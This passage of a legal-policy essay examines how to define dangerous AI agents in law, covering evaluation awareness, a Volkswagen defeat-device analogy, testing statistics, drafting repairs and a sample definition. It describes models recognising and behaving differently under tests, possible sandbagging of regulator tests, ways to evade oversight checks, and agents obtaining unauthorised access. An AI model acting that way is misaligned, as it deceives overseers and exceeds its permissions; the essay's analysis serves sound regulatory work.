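There is now direct evidence for Cohen and colleagues' worry that a capable agent may recognise a safety test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one item from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

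Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how a model behaves. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found patterns inside the model associated with recognising a test. When they suppressed those patterns, the model behaved worse in some tests, so part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on treating the situation as a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's testing, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

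Regulators have already been misled by products that detect when they are being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The diesel cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments.

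American law already called this a "defeat device", which is roughly a part of the emissions system that makes the controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. The definition depends on how the car performs under different conditions, so it applies no matter how the car detects the test.

A similar rule would be harder to apply to AI. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote the software, and some of them went to prison, but a language model may learn to recognise tests from its training data without anyone at the company wanting it to. A law against deliberate cheating alone would not cover such a model, but punishing companies for every difference between tested and actual behaviour would hold them responsible for something they may not know how to prevent. A middle course would be to withdraw the test result when a difference is unexplained, and penalise only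 companies that trained the model on the test or hid what they knew.

Regulators would also need an equivalent of the portable instruments that measure a car's emissions on the road. The EU added road tests after the scandal. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is comparing test results with logs from actual use. Dangerous behavior may be harder to catch this way than emissions, because a diesel engine pollutes on every trip, while an agent may do something dangerous only once in many thousands of tasks.

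Ruling out rare bad behaviour takes a very large number of test runs. If an agent behaves well in n independent runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bad behaviour is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs, about as many as METR uses to evaluate a model, therefore rule out only rates above 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs, even assuming the agent behaves the same in tests as in real use.

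### What an imperfect test would need

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that regulators routinely rely on imperfect tests. Most American states forbid driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more, although some people drive badly below that level and others drive tolerably above it. Even so, few people would replace the limit with a ban on driving while "too drunk to drive" and let courts decide what that means. Authorities also approve vehicles after tests that cover only a small part of what happens on real roads.

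This is a good reply to anyone who demands a perfect measure of agency. But the alcohol limit works because different police officers get nearly the same reading from the same driver, the instrument's error is small and known, and drivers cannot lower the reading by realising that they are being tested. Where a product can detect the test, as cars can in emissions testing, regulators have had to add surprise checks and penalties for cheating. Carmakers run most American emissions tests themselves, but the EPA repeats some of them.

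A time horizon could meet some of these conditions if a public body set the tasks, the success rate, the scaffold and the budget, and paid testers whom the developer did not choose. The body would have to keep writing longer tasks and keep them secret. It would also have to work quickly, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model and does not get to all of them.

Lawmakers would still have to decide who has the burden of proof. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is 5.3 to 66 hours, so a law with an eight-hour threshold would not cover it if the regulator had to show that its horizon is above eight hours, but would cover it if Anthropic had to show that it is not. Letting the burden of proof determine coverage is tolerable if the consequence is having to file a report, but much less so if it is prison.

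No test of goal-directedness yet meets even the first condition, that two competent testers get the same answer. They would have to agree beforehand on which goal to look for, and the two leading accounts disagree about whether a thermostat is goal-directed. A statute could instead require the blocked-permission test and limit how often an agent may get round the block. It would then regulate one specific behaviour, which a court can understand and a company can check, without needing the term "goal-directed".

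## Drafting methods that reduce overreach and evasion

Every definition of dangerous agents will misclassify some agents, so a drafter has to decide which errors to tolerate. That depends on how rare dangerous agents are and on what the law requires of the people it covers.

### Why breadth and duty must match

Suppose the companies in a country run 1,000,000 programs, 200 of which are dangerous agents, and a legal definition covers 90% of those agents and only 1% of the other programs. This definition would be far more accurate than the 1999 definition of an "electronic agent", which covers almost any program that acts without review. But the law would still cover 9,998 harmless programs (1% of 999,800) and 180 dangerous agents, so fewer than one in fifty of the programs it covered would be dangerous.

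Whether that is acceptable depends on the duty. The costs in this table are also invented.

| Duty | Cost per program | Total cost | Cost per dangerous agent covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the program in a register | $100 | $1 million | $5,700 |
| Keep logs and name a responsible person | $5,000 | $51 million | $283,000 |
| Pass an outside audit | $200,000 | $2 billion | $11.3 million |

A register could easily be worth $5,700 for each dangerous agent on it. Audits at $11.3 million per agent would be hard to defend. A criminal ban would be much worse, because about 98% of the people breaking it would own a harmless program. A legislature can either reduce the duty or make the definition more accurate.

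### Five repairs

#### Requiring several properties at once

If a second test is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, a law that requires both covers 162 of the 200 agents and only 100 harmless programs. It misses 38 agents, compared with 20 under one test. Real tests rarely exclude this many harmless programs, because those that meet one test tend to meet the other. A payroll program that runs unattended, for example, usually also has permission to move money.

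The EU's AI Act uses this method for AI in regulated products. In the version passed in 2024, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system covered by one of the listed product laws is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside safety assessment. This leaves out AI in products that makers may certify themselves. California legislators did something similar with SB 1047, a frontier-model bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that critics expected its compute threshold to cover more and more models as computing got cheaper, so legislators amended the bill to cover only models that also cost at least $100 million in computing.

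Schuett recommends definitions that combine different kinds of elements. His example is a law on facial recognition systems used for law enforcement and built with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Such a law would not cover a phone that recognises its owner. But a police force could avoid the law by buying a system trained in another way, which might be just as likely to misidentify a suspect.

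Each requirement added to a definition gives companies another way to fall outside it. Nvidia, for example, stayed within the export rules by slowing only its chips' data transfer. Drafters should therefore prefer properties that a company cannot remove without making the system safer.

#### Listed exclusions

Exclusions remove named cases from a broad rule. New York City's hiring law excludes spreadsheets and calculators in this way. Under the EU's AI Act, a system with a use listed in Annex III can escape the high-risk tier if it only:

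- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepares material for an assessment

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an exempt border-control program that scans visa files, sorts them into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. The program loses the exemption if it labels documents "useful" or "less useful", or suggests what an official should do next.

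Such examples make the rule easy to apply, but the company applies it to its own system. It must document its reasoning and register the system, and authorities can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Once a system fits an exclusion and doesn't profile people, nobody separately assesses how dangerous it is, and the European Commission accepts that "certain risks might remain".

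This is a problem for agents, because "narrow procedural task" describes a job and not what the system can access. An agent that sorts documents may hold an administrator's password for the whole server. The draft partly addresses this by denying the exemption to parts of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Freshfields points out that only genuinely separable components can still qualify, so companies will probably argue about what counts as separable.

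#### A presumption the company can rebut

A presumption lets a legislature use a rough measure and leaves companies to correct its mistakes. The EU's compute threshold works this way. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company that disagrees may present arguments when it notifies the Commission, but can succeed only "exceptionally". The company bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the company must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

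This puts the burden of proof on whoever has the evidence, so a regulator need not prove how capable a model is before the duties begin. It is affordable for a few dozen frontier models but would be expensive for the 10,000 harmless programs in the example. If each owner spent $10,000 on a rebuttal, they would spend $100 million in total to show that the law should never have covered their programs.

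A company that tests its own model has a reason to aim for a low score. A presumption therefore works better when the company has to rebut it with a fact that an inspector can check, such as the agent having no payment account and no internet connection, rather than with a claim that the agent is not very capable.

#### A power to update the line

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The threshold in force in late July 2026 is still 10^25, so the Commission has had the power to change it for two years without using it.

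In the United States, it is also unclear how much agencies may decide. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to set a number, but it would be risky to write "long-term" in a statute and expect courts to accept the agency's interpretation. Aspen Digital therefore goes too far when it warns, in a handbook on AI definitions for legislative staff, that Congress must now get definitions right itself.

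Regulators may also update a threshold too late if it uses a measure that changes as fast as agents' time horizons. A statute could include a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically if the regulator does nothing. The formula would not help, though, if the measure stopped tracking ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but, they think, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's compute threshold.

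#### Clauses that look to substance

Tax authorities have dealt with evasion for much longer than AI regulators. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax due on a dividend. She created a corporation, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days later and received the shares. Each step followed the wording of the statute on corporate reorganisations. The US Supreme Court still upheld the tax, because the new corporation had no business purpose. Since 2010, a federal statute has required in such cases that the transaction meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax effects, and that the taxpayer have a substantial non-tax purpose.

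A similar clause for agents would test whether an arrangement changes what the agent can do or only its legal classification. The EU's draft guidelines already take this approach to split systems and to terms of service that forbid high-risk uses. In the same draft, the European Commission notes that the Act's public-sector categories cover systems for private firms acting on a public authority's behalf, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by selling only to contractors.

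Distillation could be treated in the same way. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's 2025 guidelines count both the original model's compute and the compute used to distil it when determining whether the smaller model is general-purpose. If the systemic-risk threshold also counted both, a company could not get below it by distilling a large model into a small one.

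General clauses against avoidance create uncertainty. Engineers have good reasons to split long jobs into short runs, so a company can usually name a purpose other than avoiding the law. A tax court can settle such a dispute years later and order payment with interest, but an AI agent may do its damage before a court rules. In a criminal statute, a general clause could also be too vague to enforce. A narrower clause, such as "runs that share notes count as one run", prevents fewer kinds of avoidance, but engineers can tell in advance what it covers.

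### Alternatives to defining the agent

#### Sources of risk

Schuett would define a law's scope by the sources of risk. He thinks no single technique, use or capability covers every dangerous system, so he combines them.

The main objection is that legislators must know the risks in advance, and a general-purpose agent may create one that nobody listed. Schuett acknowledges this problem for systems that match people at most mental work, since a regulator learns little from a list of uses when a system can do almost anything. He suggests regulating abilities that might lead to such systems, including recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". That definition would include a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

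Aspen Digital suggests that some laws need not mention AI at all. Discrimination and unsafe products existed before AI, and a law against the harm doesn't become outdated when the technology changes. But older laws often assume that a person acted, so the federal hacking statute may not cover an agent that breaks into a computer against its user's wishes.

#### The largest developers as companies

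Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most powerful systems, regardless of which models they build. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

The duties would cover the whole company, because some risks do not come from any one model. An employee might sabotage safety systems, or a stolen research secret might let a foreign government build its own models. Several models that are safe alone may also be dangerous together. The company could report new abilities at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide when an altered model counts as "new". Such a law would have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, because coverage would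 not depend on release.

The sample text still has to define AI research, and it does so partly by the aim of building models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". That phrase is as vague as anything in the superintelligence bills, but it does less harm here because so few companies spend $1 billion.

A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking, and that there are so few firms that any attempt would be obvious. They are less able to address the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers, and admit that they lack a "very good answer" on how to regulate systems behind the frontier. The problem is worse for agents, because a business that only runs purchased agents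 may spend nothing on AI research.

#### Permissions

A law could instead base duties on what a system is allowed to do. Schuett compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its user of friends' birthdays and one that can buy things. Both might run on the same model, but only the second can spend the user's money. Such a law might require logs for any system that can spend more than $10,000 or delete a customer's records, and an outside review for one that can change a power grid's settings.

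Lawyers already ask about an agent's permissions when it causes trouble. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, questions about an agent's authority depend on the permissions, credentials, instructions and system access that a company gave it. The firm also describes guidance in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urges giving agents only the access their work requires ("least-privilege access").

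Permissions have an advantage over most other triggers, because a company that wants to escape the law has to take access away from its agent. Adding an approval button may be only a formality, but removing the agent's password to the payment system makes it hard for the agent to make payments.

The main objection is that you can't tell from a system's permissions how it uses them. A bank's payroll script may move $50 million a month by following the same fixed steps every time. An agent may also obtain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Those agents officially had very few permissions outside their test environment.

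#### Liability after harm

California's AB 316 avoids most of the problem because it applies only after someone has been harmed. The governor signed it in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Baker Botts. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

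The statute's definition of AI is nearly the same as the EU's and just as broad, but the breadth hardly matters. The owner of a smart thermostat has nothing to register or test, and loses only the defense that the AI acted on its own, which probably would have failed anyway. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used this defense successfully. It describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

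The law doesn't make a company liable for everything its agent does, because the injured person must still prove the case and the defendant may argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and the enacted text expressly preserves evidence on causation and foreseeability. Preserving this evidence helps the makers of open-ended agents in particular, because such agents often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

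Timing is the larger objection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation will almost certainly come too late if governments wait for frontier systems to cause concrete harm. A lawsuit also requires a known defendant who can pay. OpenAI could pay for most damage its agents do, but a three-person company that runs a hundred agents probably could not.

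### A sample definition

The following definition combines tool access, unsupervised action over several steps, and a capability test, and includes some of the repairs. The operator of a covered agent would have to register it, keep logs, and name a person who can shut it down, even if no one sells or releases the agent.

A "covered agent" is a system consisting of one or more trained models, together with their software, tools, accounts and permissions, that:

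1. can use tools to run code, change or delete data, spend money or use passwords on any computer system;
2. can take more than 20 actions in a row without effective review, where a model chooses each action in light of earlier results; and
3. completes at least one in five of the regulator's test tasks, in any one field, that take a skilled person eight hours or more.

Three further rules apply:

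- A review is effective only if the reviewer sees each action before it takes effect, can refuse it, and refuses at least nine in ten of the forbidden actions that the regulator inserts as a check.
- Runs that pass notes or instructions to one another count as one run.
- If a model has passed the capability test in any scaffold, every system built on it presumably passes too. The operator can rebut this by showing that the system lacks the tools for such tasks.

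The success rate is set low because an intruder can try again after a failure. The inserted actions copy a method from airports, where software shows security screeners false images of weapons to check that they are paying attention. The numbers 20 and eight are arbitrary, and the regulator would need the power to change them.

| System | Uses tools | Acts without effective review | Passes the capability test | Covered? | Should be covered |
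|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Arguably | Only if it learns | No | No | No |
| Scheduled script that emails overdue invoices | Yes | No, because no model chooses its actions | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | No | Only if it learned to play | No | No | No |
| Chatbot without tools | No | No | No, once the operator rebuts the presumption | No | No |
| Coding agent that works for hours with tools and no approvals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
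| The same coding agent in disguise | Yes | Yes, because the employee approves without reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definition classifies all six systems correctly, but this is weak evidence that it works, because it is easy to write a definition that fits six known cases. Attempts to evade it by exploiting its wording are a harder test.

### Three attempts to evade it

An operator could train its employee to recognise the actions the regulator inserts. If these are crude, such as a command to delete every file, the employee can catch nine in ten and approve everything else without reading it. The regulator could insert subtler actions, but an honest reviewer would then miss more of them too. The check works against an employee who never reads anything, but does much less against a plan whose early steps look innocent, since a careful reviewer might also approve those.

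An agent could stay below the limit of 20 actions by writing a 2,000-line program and running it as a single action. The program might change thousands of files, but the model would have chosen only one action. The drafter could count every operation that model-written code performs, but the definition would then include a capable assistant that writes a script to rename 500 holiday photos. This evasion has a drawback for the operator, because a program with fixed steps is worse at finding another route when something blocks it. If the program calls the model for help, the rule on linked runs applies.

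A company could privately train a small model to break into computers and never submit it to the regulator. The model might meet the capability requirement, but without a test result no presumption would apply, and nobody outside the company would know the model exists. Even if the regulator found and tested it, the model may detect the test and perform badly. The definition fails in this case, and more careful wording would not help much. The government would need informants, inspections or evidence from an attack.

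The definition also covers many agents that have never harmed anyone. The leading models now far exceed the eight-hour threshold, so the capability test excludes few of the coding agents that companies use. If the million programs in the example included 50,000 such agents, registering them at $100 each would cost $5 million. Auditing them at $200,000 each would cost $10 billion, mostly to examine agents that repair websites and write test code.
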